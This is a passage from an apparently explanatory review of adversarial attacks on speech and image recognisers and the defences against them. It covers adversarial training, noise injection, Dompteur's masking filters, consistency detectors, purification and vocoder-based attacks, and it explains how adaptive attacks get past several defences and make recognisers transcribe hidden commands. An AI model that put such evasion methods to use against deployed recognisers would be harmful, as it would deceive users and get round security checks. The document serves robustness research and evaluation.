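A comparison between two image networks is more convincing because they resisted attacks about equally well. The first was designed to reduce aliasing. The second started with filters modelled on the primate visual cortex and had random noise in its responses. People recognised far more metamers from the first network.

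This is possible because the two measures concern different sets of sounds. For a recording of the word "market", a network is robust if it gives the label "market" to every sound that people can't tell apart from the recording. It passes the metamer test if people hear "market" in every sound that produces the same network response as the recording. Training can expand the range of sounds that the network labels "market" to include the first set, while many noise-like sounds still produce the same response as the recording.

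A robustness score is therefore a poor measure of how human-like a network's features are, even though adversarial training tends to improve them. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about the training procedure helps, other than the robustness it produces. It may take only a little of it. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained image classifiers on perturbations of different maximum sizes. On CIFAR-10, the figures were:

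| Largest pixel change in training (out of 255) | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attacks of up to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 89.8% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 87.3% | 47.4% |

Aggarwal and colleagues then mapped which pixels mattered most to each classifier's answer. The ordinary classifier's map looked like noise, while the maps for all the adversarially trained classifiers resembled the object. This was true even of the classifier trained on the smallest changes, which had almost no resistance to the stronger attack and had lost no ordinary accuracy. The researchers judged the maps by eye, so this is weaker evidence than a recognition test. But if most of the benefit comes from training on the smallest perturbations, that would explain why further robustness predicts so little. The CochResNet50 results fit this idea, since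 training with the smaller of two perturbation limits helped and training with the larger didn't, though one pair of networks could differ for many reasons.

### Noise after a simulated cochlea

Audio networks can also be made robust without adversarial training. Dapello and colleagues adapted the noisy image network to sound by adding fresh random noise to the cochleagram each time their word-recognition network processed a clip. The noise imitates the variation in how nerve cells respond to the same sound.

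A network with a suitable amount of added noise withstood attacks nearly as well as an adversarially trained network when the attack could change each number in the waveform only by a limited amount. When the limit was on the total size of the perturbation, the adversarially trained network did best, but the noisy network still beat the undefended one. Training the noisy network took about 18 hours, compared with 114 for adversarial training on the same hardware.

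The most effective noise was strong, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the average value in the cochleagram. This may be why it helped and the random perturbations in the metamer experiments did not. Those were only as large as the adversarial perturbations. Training with ordinary background noise wasn't enough either, since all the networks, including the undefended one, had learned from speech mixed with other sounds at signal-to-noise ratios between −10 and 10 decibels.

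Random responses can make a network look robust by making the attacker's calculations unreliable. Dapello and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging eight runs of the network at every step of the attack, and using more than eight did not make the attack stronger. When they switched the noise off, the network was less robust than with it on but still more robust than a network trained without noise, so training with noise had evidently changed what the later stages learned.

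To find out how the two defences worked, Dapello and colleagues compared a network's responses to many slightly perturbed versions of one clip or picture. At each stage the responses form a cloud of points. The researchers summarised its size as a width,

$$\text{width} = R\sqrt{D},$$

where $R$ is the cloud's radius and $D$ the number of dimensions it spreads over. A cloud with a radius of 2 in nine dimensions is as wide as one with a radius of 3 in four.

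In the image networks, adversarial training kept the spread of responses to perturbed pictures about the same from stage to stage, so a small change in the picture remained a small change inside the network. In the noisy networks, that spread grew much wider. But the noise also spread out the responses to the unaltered picture, and for weak attacks the two sets of responses overlapped. A perturbation has little effect on the answer if it moves the response no further than the noise does.

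The noisy audio network showed similar overlap at the cochleagram. But when it ran without noise, its internal geometry looked like that of the adversarially trained network. So noise may protect a network both by training its later stages to respond more steadily and by hiding small perturbations while the network runs. Noise helps only up to a point because, as it increases, the clouds for different words also overlap. Accuracy under attack peaked at a middle level of noise.

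Dapello and colleagues suggest that the noisy network learned a more human-like representation. They inferred this from its robustness and did not test its metamers on listeners. The later comparison of image networks gives some reason to doubt this, because the noisy network's metamers were the less recognisable ones in that study.

They also warn that successful perturbations of this kind are often audible. In their adversarial training, each number in the waveform could change by at most 0.001, and the clips had an average amplitude of 0.1, so the signal-to-noise ratio was at least 40 decibels. Such perturbations are faint, but listeners in Vadillo and Santana's experiment often noticed perturbations whose peaks averaged 40 decibels or more below those of the speech. Adversarial training still makes sense with audible perturbations, as long as people still hear the same word. But a network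 that withstands them has learned to tolerate sounds that people notice but can ignore, which is different from being insensitive to sounds people can't hear.

### Robustness from large and varied data

A third way to make models robust is to train them on far more speech, recorded in many different conditions. Whisper is the best-known example. Its English-only versions were trained on 438,000 hours of transcribed speech, and its multilingual versions on a further 243,000. It works well with background noise and unfamiliar recordings, although its developers did not add artificial distortions to the training data.

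In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether Whisper's robustness extended to adversarial perturbations. They attacked 75 audiobook sentences and compared Whisper with a SpeechBrain recogniser that had a similar design but far less training data. The table gives the percentage of words each system got wrong.

| Recogniser | Parameters | Clean speech | White noise at 0 dB | Crafted noise at 40 dB | Crafted noise at 35 dB |
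|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper base, English-only | 74 million | 3.0% | 64.7% | 81.7% | 92.8% |
| Whisper small, English-only | 244 million | 1.9% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| Whisper small, multilingual | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper large, multilingual | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

Whisper performed much better than SpeechBrain with white noise, and even its base version, less than half SpeechBrain's size, made fewer errors. With crafted noise, SpeechBrain did about as well as the small versions of Whisper and better than the base version. Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's huge training set did not make it more resistant to these attacks. Larger versions of Whisper were more resistant, but the multilingual versions all learned from the same data, so differences in training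 data can't explain the improvement with size.

White noise as powerful as the speech made the largest version of the model get 32.6% of the words wrong, and crafted noise with only one ten-thousandth of the speech's power caused slightly more errors.

Whisper resisted targeted attacks somewhat better. Olivier and Raj tried to make each recogniser transcribe 17 recordings as one chosen sentence. They succeeded every time with SpeechBrain and on 53% to 100% of the recordings with the versions of Whisper. They counted an attack as a success only if the signal-to-noise ratio was at least 30 decibels, but they report averages slightly below that for two of the larger multilingual versions, so those two success rates may be too high.

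More training data in a language did seem to reduce another weakness. Multilingual Whisper identifies the language before transcribing, and a perturbation at 45 decibels could make it choose the wrong one. In a medium-sized version, this raised the word error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which were rare in the training data. For the best-represented languages, such as English and Italian, the rate rose by 16 to 60 percentage points. Even in those languages, the model was far easier to mislead about which language it was hearing than a person who speaks the language.

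Whisper was still vulnerable in 2026 to Liao and colleagues' vocoder-based alterations. Xie and colleagues tried to attack live speech, which is much harder, but their attack barely affected a small version of Whisper.

More varied training data also doesn't appear to produce more human-like invariances, at least in vision. Feather and colleagues tested 26 image networks on unusual pictures such as line drawings and silhouettes, which networks trained on very large collections generally classify better. Performance on two benchmarks had correlations of −0.16 and −0.17 with metamer recognition, neither statistically significant. The audio experiments included no networks trained on comparably large collections.

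### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Because Whisper tolerates random noise, Olivier and Raj tried a simple defence: adding noise to every recording before transcription to try to mask the perturbation. With the base multilingual version, this cut the error rate under attack at 40 decibels from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised the error rate on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. Both error rates were higher with stronger noise, at 27.8% under attack and 18.9% on clean speech.

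Adversarial training usually has a drawback too. In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, an early study of environmental sound classifiers, Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) found that it lowered accuracy on unaltered sounds across several network designs. Attackers needed larger perturbations to fool the trained classifiers, but when the size was unlimited, they could still succeed more than 90% of the time. A large enough perturbation can also turn one sound into another for people, so this success rate does not necessarily reveal a defect in the classifiers.

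The best recent figures come from Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*. They tested large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM on four classification tasks, using four attacks at 30 decibels, two of them designed with knowledge of the defence. A recording counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all four attacks. The table gives their results for wav2vec 2.0. "Full" means adversarial training of the whole network separately for each task, and "shared" is a method that needs less computation because it does most of it once for all tasks.

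| Task | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Full: clean | Full: attacked | Shared: clean | Shared: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a spoken keyword | 95.2% | 5.5% | 91.0% | 82.9% | 92.3% | 67.4% |
| Recognise what a command asks for | 94.1% | 2.7% | 90.8% | 77.5% | 91.6% | 66.7% |
| Identify the speaker | 87.6% | 0.5% | 82.1% | 53.0% | 83.6% | 37.7% |
| Recognise emotion | 67.5% | 0.8% | 62.6% | 38.7% | 64.0% | 29.6% |

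Full adversarial training raised average accuracy under attack from about 2% to 63% but lowered clean accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. Errors on clean keywords nearly doubled, from 4.8% to 9.0%. Someone whose smart speaker is never attacked would notice only the extra errors.

The shared method first trains the network on 100 hours of unlabelled speech to keep its responses steady under attack. A small classifier then learns each task from ordinary recordings. Mousavi and colleagues explain the aim with a simple condition,

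$$\lVert r\rVert < m,$$

where $r$ is how far a perturbation moves the network's internal response and $m$ is the distance from the original response to the nearest point at which the answer changes. If a perturbation moves the response by 0.2 and the nearest boundary is 0.3 away, the answer can't change. Robustness therefore depends on small movements and wide margins.

A network can reduce how far perturbations move its responses by responding less to everything. Mousavi and colleagues normally prevent this by penalizing departures from the original network's responses to clean speech. When they removed the penalty, perturbations moved the responses 93% less than in the ordinary network, compared with 82% less with the penalty. But clean accuracy fell by 20.8 points instead of 2.1, and accuracy under attack rose by only 13.5 points instead of 43.8. The network had become less sensitive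 partly by losing differences that the task required. Tramèr and colleagues described the same trade-off for images. Without tests on listeners, we can't tell whether people hear the differences this large speech model lost.

The first stage of the shared method took 18.9 hours on one graphics processor, and each task then took 0.37 hours. Full adversarial training took 10.7 hours per task, so the shared method is faster for two or more tasks. Mousavi and colleagues did not make metamers of any of their networks, so it remains unknown whether adversarial training gives large speech models more human-like invariances, as it did for the small networks of Feather and colleagues.

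Transcription is harder to protect than classification because the recogniser has to get a long series of words right, each from a large vocabulary. *TransferBreaker*, which studies attacks that carry over from a public recogniser to privately fine-tuned copies, reports that standard adversarial training during fine-tuning left too many errors under attack for practical use. Its method changes the inner part of Mądry's formula to find perturbations that damage the fixed public model instead of the copy being trained, since those are the ones an outside attacker can make. Together with two further measures, this cut the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%.

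A recogniser trained on perturbations built from a public model may have learned little more than to resist attacks on that model's particular weaknesses. An early form of the defence gave limited protection against an attacker who used it to train a similar copy and built perturbations on that copy. The researchers therefore trained with perturbations based on both the public model and the model being trained. This greatly improved resistance to the better-informed attacker, but lost some of the protection against attacks built on the public model.

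## Tests of defences

A recogniser that resists one attacker may fail against another who knows how its defence works. Adversarial training and the many other defences all have this problem. Most of the others rest on a guess about why machines and people respond differently to sound. If perturbations are in sound that people can't hear, engineers can remove that sound. If models rely on patterns that nobody can name, engineers can train them to use recognisable properties instead. They can also leave the recogniser unchanged and either reject recordings that don't behave like natural speech or clean every recording before transcribing it. If the test was fair, a defence's success or failure is some evidence about the guess behind it.

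### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is a test in which the attacker knows the defence and tries to defeat it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, say that anyone who proposes a defence must attempt such an attack on it.

A defence might round every number in the waveform to the nearest multiple of 256. Values of 1,000 and 1,100 would both become 1,024, so the rounding would remove a perturbation that raised 1,000 to 1,100. Attacks made without knowledge of the rounding would mostly fail. An attacker who knows about it could look for changes that survive, so the strength of the defence depends on how loud those changes have to be.

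Rounding also disrupts the attacker's usual calculation, because a tiny change in the waveform usually doesn't change the rounded version. The search stalls and the recogniser looks robust, though many perturbations might still fool it. We learn nothing about a recogniser's features when an attack fails this way.

The scoring method also affects how strong a defence appears. If two attacks each fool a recogniser on a different half of 100 recordings, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both will fool it on all 100. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each input by the best attack against it.

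A defence may be unsafe even if its inventors have tested it with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The inventors of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks, but the paper's attacks, which were generally simpler, got past all thirteen.

### Removing what people cannot hear

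Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, set out to make attacks audible so that a victim has some chance of noticing them. They point out that no defence can block every attack without also rejecting genuine speech, because an attacker who controls the sound can always replace it with a plain spoken command.

Their system, Dompteur (French for "tamer"), is a version of Kaldi with two filters. One removes everything below 200 hertz and above 7,000 hertz. The other compares the level $S(t,k)$ of the recording at each time $t$ and frequency $k$ with the masking threshold $H(t,k)$, and multiplies the sound there by

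$$M(t,k)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S(t,k)\le H(t,k)+\Phi,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\Phi=0$, the filter removes only what the hearing model predicts people can't hear. At higher settings it also removes sounds somewhat above the threshold.

Eisenhofer and colleagues then trained the recogniser from scratch on about 81 hours of filtered speech, so that it never learned to use the missing parts. It got 6.10% of words wrong with $\Phi=0$, compared with 5.90% for ordinary Kaldi, so the inaudible detail evidently helps very little in recognising words.

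*Dompteur: Taming Audio Adversarial Examples* also tests whether ordinary Kaldi uses sound that people can't hear. When a masking filter removed this sound from the speech, Kaldi's error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, whereas Dompteur's rose only from 6.10% to 6.33% on speech without the filter. The researchers conclude that Kaldi relies on the inaudible sound. That may be right, but the filter also leaves gaps in the spectrogram that were absent from Kaldi's training data, and these gaps could have caused some of the errors.

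For the adaptive attack, Eisenhofer and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the recogniser and both filters, and set no limit on the added sound. The attacker tried to make the recogniser transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". For each recording, the researchers kept the least noisy successful attack from several runs. The table gives the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over the successful attacks.

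| System | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 of 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 13 | 2 of 50 | −13.7 dB |
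| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | None | – |

The paper's headline result is that Dompteur forces the attacker to add 24.33 decibels more noise. This is the difference between the masked attack on Kaldi and the attack on Dompteur at $\Phi=12$, and the Dompteur figure is based on two successful attacks. In those two, the added sound had roughly 36 times the power of the speech.

Removing only the inaudible sound gave much less protection. At $\Phi=0$ every attack still succeeded, though with 2.4 decibels more noise than the unmasked attack on ordinary Kaldi and 5.4 decibels more than the masked one. When the attacker started from music instead of speech, all 50 attacks on this version succeeded with slightly less added sound than the unmasked attack needed on ordinary Kaldi.

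One likely reason is that the filter keeps or removes each part of the sound based on its total level, so it doesn't remove small changes to loud parts. Suppose one frequency in a vowel has an amplitude of 1,000, and the attacker raises it to 1,010. It is still far above the threshold, so the filter keeps it, along with the change. But its level has risen by less than 0.1 decibels, which is probably too little for anyone to notice.

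The strong protection came from discarding much of what people can hear. At $\Phi=12$ the filter removes sounds with up to 16 times the power they need to be audible. Some of the removed sound helps with recognising words, since the error rate on ordinary speech reached 7.83% at $\Phi=14$. Dompteur at these settings may be less sensitive than ordinary Kaldi to sounds people can't hear, but it also discards differences they can hear. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not test whether this makes Dompteur easier to fool with commands that people hear as noise.

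Limiting the frequency range contributed little. In a separate test without the masking filter, Eisenhofer and colleagues tried six frequency ranges on 20 recordings each. The signal-to-noise ratio of the successful attacks stayed between 7.3 and 8.5 decibels, because the attacker put more of the perturbation into the remaining frequencies. Cutting everything above 3,000 hertz reduced the number of successful attacks, though, to 11 or 12 out of 20.

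Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people online to rate the sound quality of audio clips from 0 to 100. Each person rated six sets of clips, two each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained the original, a deliberately noisy version, a masked attack on Kaldi and attacks on Dompteur at three settings. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't tell the noisy version from the original. The version people heard explained about 77% of the variation in their ratings, and the researchers conclude that attacks on Dompteur are clearly audible.

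That percentage is less impressive than it seems, because the original and the deliberately noisy version would differ sharply in any such test. The two speech sets must also have used the only two successful attacks at $\Phi=12$. But almost anyone would notice noise many times stronger than the speech, so the conclusion is reliable for that setting.

The listeners rated quality and did not report words. Eisenhofer and colleagues write that the eventual goal is a recogniser that can be fooled only by changes so large that people hear the attacker's sentence too. They call Dompteur a first step, and there is no evidence that attackers of Dompteur had to use the cues people use.

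### Training on properties that people can name

Another defence is to make a model base its answer on properties that people recognise. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer tested this in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025), using networks that predict the emotion in a piece of music. The networks' training data included 360 excerpts from film soundtracks, which experts had rated on eight scales, including tension, sadness and tenderness.

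One network first had to estimate seven qualities that musicians had rated: melodiousness, articulation, rhythmic stability, tonal stability, rhythmic complexity, dissonance, and whether the music sounds major or minor. It then calculated each emotion $e_j$ as a weighted sum of the seven estimates $m_i$:

$$e_j = b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_{ji}\,m_i,$$

where training sets the weights $w_{ji}$ and the constant $b_j$. Anyone can inspect the weights to see, for example, how much dissonance adds to the predicted tension. An attacker can change the prediction only by changing the seven estimates.

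Hoedt and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary one that predicted emotion directly from sound. The ordinary network lacked the narrow stage of seven numbers, and such a stage might make a network robust whatever the numbers represent. They therefore also trained a control with the same design but taught it only to predict emotions, so its seven numbers could represent anything that helped it do so.

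The researchers trained every network ten times from different starting points, then used full knowledge of each network's internals to push its predictions as far as possible from the experts' ratings. Both the ordinary network and the control did badly, and some of their predictions fell far outside the rating scale. The network trained on musical qualities lost much less accuracy. It was about as robust as adversarially trained versions of the other two, without the extra computation needed to generate adversarial examples during training.

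It was slightly worse on unaltered music. Its average correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.67, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary network and 0.70 for the control. Adversarial training reduced performance by a similar amount, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.66.

The control rules out the seven-number design as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the musical qualities made the difference. The network that learned them also trained on 5,000 rated clips, whereas the control had only the soundtrack excerpts. More music, or any additional task, might have helped just as much. A stronger control would be a network trained on the same 5,000 clips to predict seven properties that mean nothing to a listener.

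The test set was also small, with only 36 excerpts, a tenth of the total. The reported significance tests appear to count each excerpt ten times, once for each round of training, so they overstate how certain the result is. Hoedt and colleagues stress that they studied one model and one task. They did not run a listening test, and people could probably hear some of the perturbations, given signal-to-noise ratios of about 32 to 37 decibels.

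Das and Chau (2022) did something similar with speech in *Hear No Evil*. They trained a recogniser both to transcribe speech and to tell American from Indian accents, and they added a second way of learning to transcribe. The table gives the percentage of the attacker's intended words that the recogniser got wrong, so a higher figure is better for the defender. The longer attack had four times as many steps as the shorter one.

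| What the recogniser learned | Shorter attack | Longer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription only | 93% | 50% |
| Transcription and accents | 98% | 58% |
| Transcription in two ways | 100% | 63% |
| Transcription in two ways, and accents | 101% | 67% |

Given more time, the attacker got a third to a half of the words through, and the error rates were still falling when Das and Chau stopped. The shorter attack alone would have made all four recognisers look nearly immune. The extra training does make attacks harder, but most of the benefit came from learning to transcribe in two ways rather than from learning about accents. This is another reason to wonder how much of Hoedt and colleagues' result depended on the meaning of the seven qualities.

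### Checking whether a recording behaves like speech

When a speech recogniser is given only the first half of an ordinary spoken sentence, it usually produces the first half of the full transcript. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, found that this often doesn't happen with adversarial recordings. DeepSpeech transcribed one of them as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but transcribed its first half as "he goes cancer".

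They turned this into a detector that flags a recording if the two transcripts differ too much. Given a random adversarial recording and a random ordinary one, the detector rated the adversarial one as more suspicious about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also caught every hidden command they tried from *CommanderSong*.

Yang and colleagues tested several adaptive attacks. The best one lowered the detector's score to about 61% when the attacker knew where the detector would cut the recording. Cutting at a random point brought the score back up to between 79% and 89%, and they concluded that the random version was robust.

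Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues were suspicious because some of these attacks had failed even with no limit on the noise the attacker could add. Under those conditions, an attack should always succeed eventually. Their own attack fooled both DeepSpeech and the random version of the detector every time. The peak of the typical perturbation had to grow from 41 units to 46 on a scale of 65,536, an increase of about 1 decibel.

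The detector had found a real difference between speech and the adversarial recordings of 2018, but that difference existed only because nobody had yet tried to make an adversarial recording consistent over time. Doing so had almost no downside for the attacker, which counts against the idea that this consistency depends on the cues people listen for.

Other detectors compare the transcripts of several recognisers, an approach that *Safety in Embodied AI* attributes to MVP-EARS. This assumes that an attack on one recogniser won't produce the same text on another. The assumption was reasonable in 2018, but it has been less so since Olivier and colleagues got most of an attacker's words to transfer between recognisers pretrained on similar speech.

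Pizarro and colleagues compare transcripts from one recogniser running with three number formats, but an attacker who accounts for all three can evade this check. They therefore combined it with a measure of the recogniser's uncertainty about each word. They report that an adaptive attacker then has to add so much noise that people would easily notice it. If a listening test confirms this, the defence would succeed in the same limited way as Dompteur.

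A similar defence failed in image recognition. It took a vote among three networks with different numerical precision, and was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated. A simple attack on all three networks together reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

### Cleaning the recording first

Yang and colleagues also tried simple ways of removing a perturbation, such as rounding the waveform, smoothing it, or halving the number of measurements per second and then restoring the original rate. On a network that recognises single commands, these defences cut the success rate of attacks from 84% to about 2% or 3% when the attacker didn't know about them. Rounding lowered accuracy on clean recordings by only 0.2 percentage points.

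Adaptive attacks on DeepSpeech succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. Yang and colleagues call the transformations ineffective, but the perturbations got much louder. Without a defence, the perturbations' peaks averaged 36 decibels below the peak of the speech. They averaged about 24 decibels below it with smoothing and about 10 with rounding, which is roughly a third of the speech's amplitude. Yang and colleagues describe most of these perturbations as tolerable to listeners, but they did no listening tests. By Dompteur's standard, which is whether a defence makes attacks audible, rounding may have worked fairly well.

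Compression discards detail more selectively. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested neural codecs, which are networks that compress speech into a short series of codes and then regenerate the sound. An untargeted attack raised the error rate of a small version of Whisper from 5.3% to 38.5%. MP3 compression lowered it to 19.6%, and the best neural codec lowered it to 8.9%. MP3 did more harm to wav2vec 2.0 than the attack did, raising its error rate from 10.1% to 17.5%, while the same neural codec lowered it to 5.2%.

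That attacker didn't know about the codec. Prescott and colleagues next tried a common kind of adaptive attack, but it approximated the compression badly, which could make the codecs look more robust than they were. A more accurate attack largely removed the apparent advantage of moderate compression over lighter and heavier settings, which shows that even an adaptive attack can be too weak to test a defence properly.

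Purification goes further and rebuilds the recording. AudioPure uses a diffusion model, a network trained to recover clean sound from noisy sound. In *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2021) search for the closest match to the input that a speech-generating network can produce, and transcribe that instead. Against six attacks on DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo, they report better accuracy and sound quality than earlier defences achieved. Both methods assume that a network trained on natural sound will reproduce the speech but not the perturbation.

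Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to several copies of a recording, runs the recogniser on each, and chooses the most common answer, without identifying the perturbation. If the noise is much stronger than the perturbation, the noisy copies of the clean and altered recordings are nearly alike, so the answer is unlikely to change. The method is easier to apply to single words than to sentences, where a program has to line up transcripts of different lengths before it can combine them.

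The noise also makes speech harder to recognise, as Olivier and Raj found with Whisper. Dapello and colleagues' noisy cochleagram works on a related principle and held up fairly well under adaptive attack, though only in a small network.

### Changes that the filters keep

Most of these methods assume that the attacker adds a faint signal to the waveform, but the vocoder-based alterations of Liao and colleagues don't fit that assumption. The researchers made their recordings with an undefended version of Whisper and then tested them on defended versions. The table compares the resulting word error rates with those for two attacks that add a signal to the waveform, one standard and one designed to transfer well.

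| Defence | No attack | Standard waveform attack | Transferable waveform attack | Vocoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Removing high frequencies | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard (transforming the audio) | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 70.9% |
| Voting across number formats | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 78.6% |
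| Adversarial training | 5.7% | 8.7% | 30.3% | 71.3% |

AudioPure almost completely undid the standard attack but barely affected the vocoder attack. WaveGuard was the most effective defence against the vocoder attack, though it still left more than half the words wrong. The transferable waveform attack did nearly as well as the vocoder attack against WaveGuard. The attacker hadn't adapted to any of these defences, so an adaptive version of the vocoder attack might do even better.

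Purification probably fails here because it restores sound to something like natural speech, which a vocoder's output already resembles. A guarantee based on the size of the perturbation may not help either, because a vocoder can change the waveform a lot while leaving the words and even the voice almost unchanged.

The ten volunteers in Liao and colleagues' study understood the altered recordings well and found no significant distortion in 92% of them when each was played on its own. The recogniser therefore seems to react to small differences within clear, audible speech, which people either miss or treat as irrelevant to the words. A filter that removes only inaudible sounds would probably leave many of these differences in place, as Dompteur's did at $\Phi=0$, though Liao and colleagues did not test Dompteur.

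Attacks that add noise can also get past such filters. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) concludes that lossy compression is not a reliable defence against adversarial audio.
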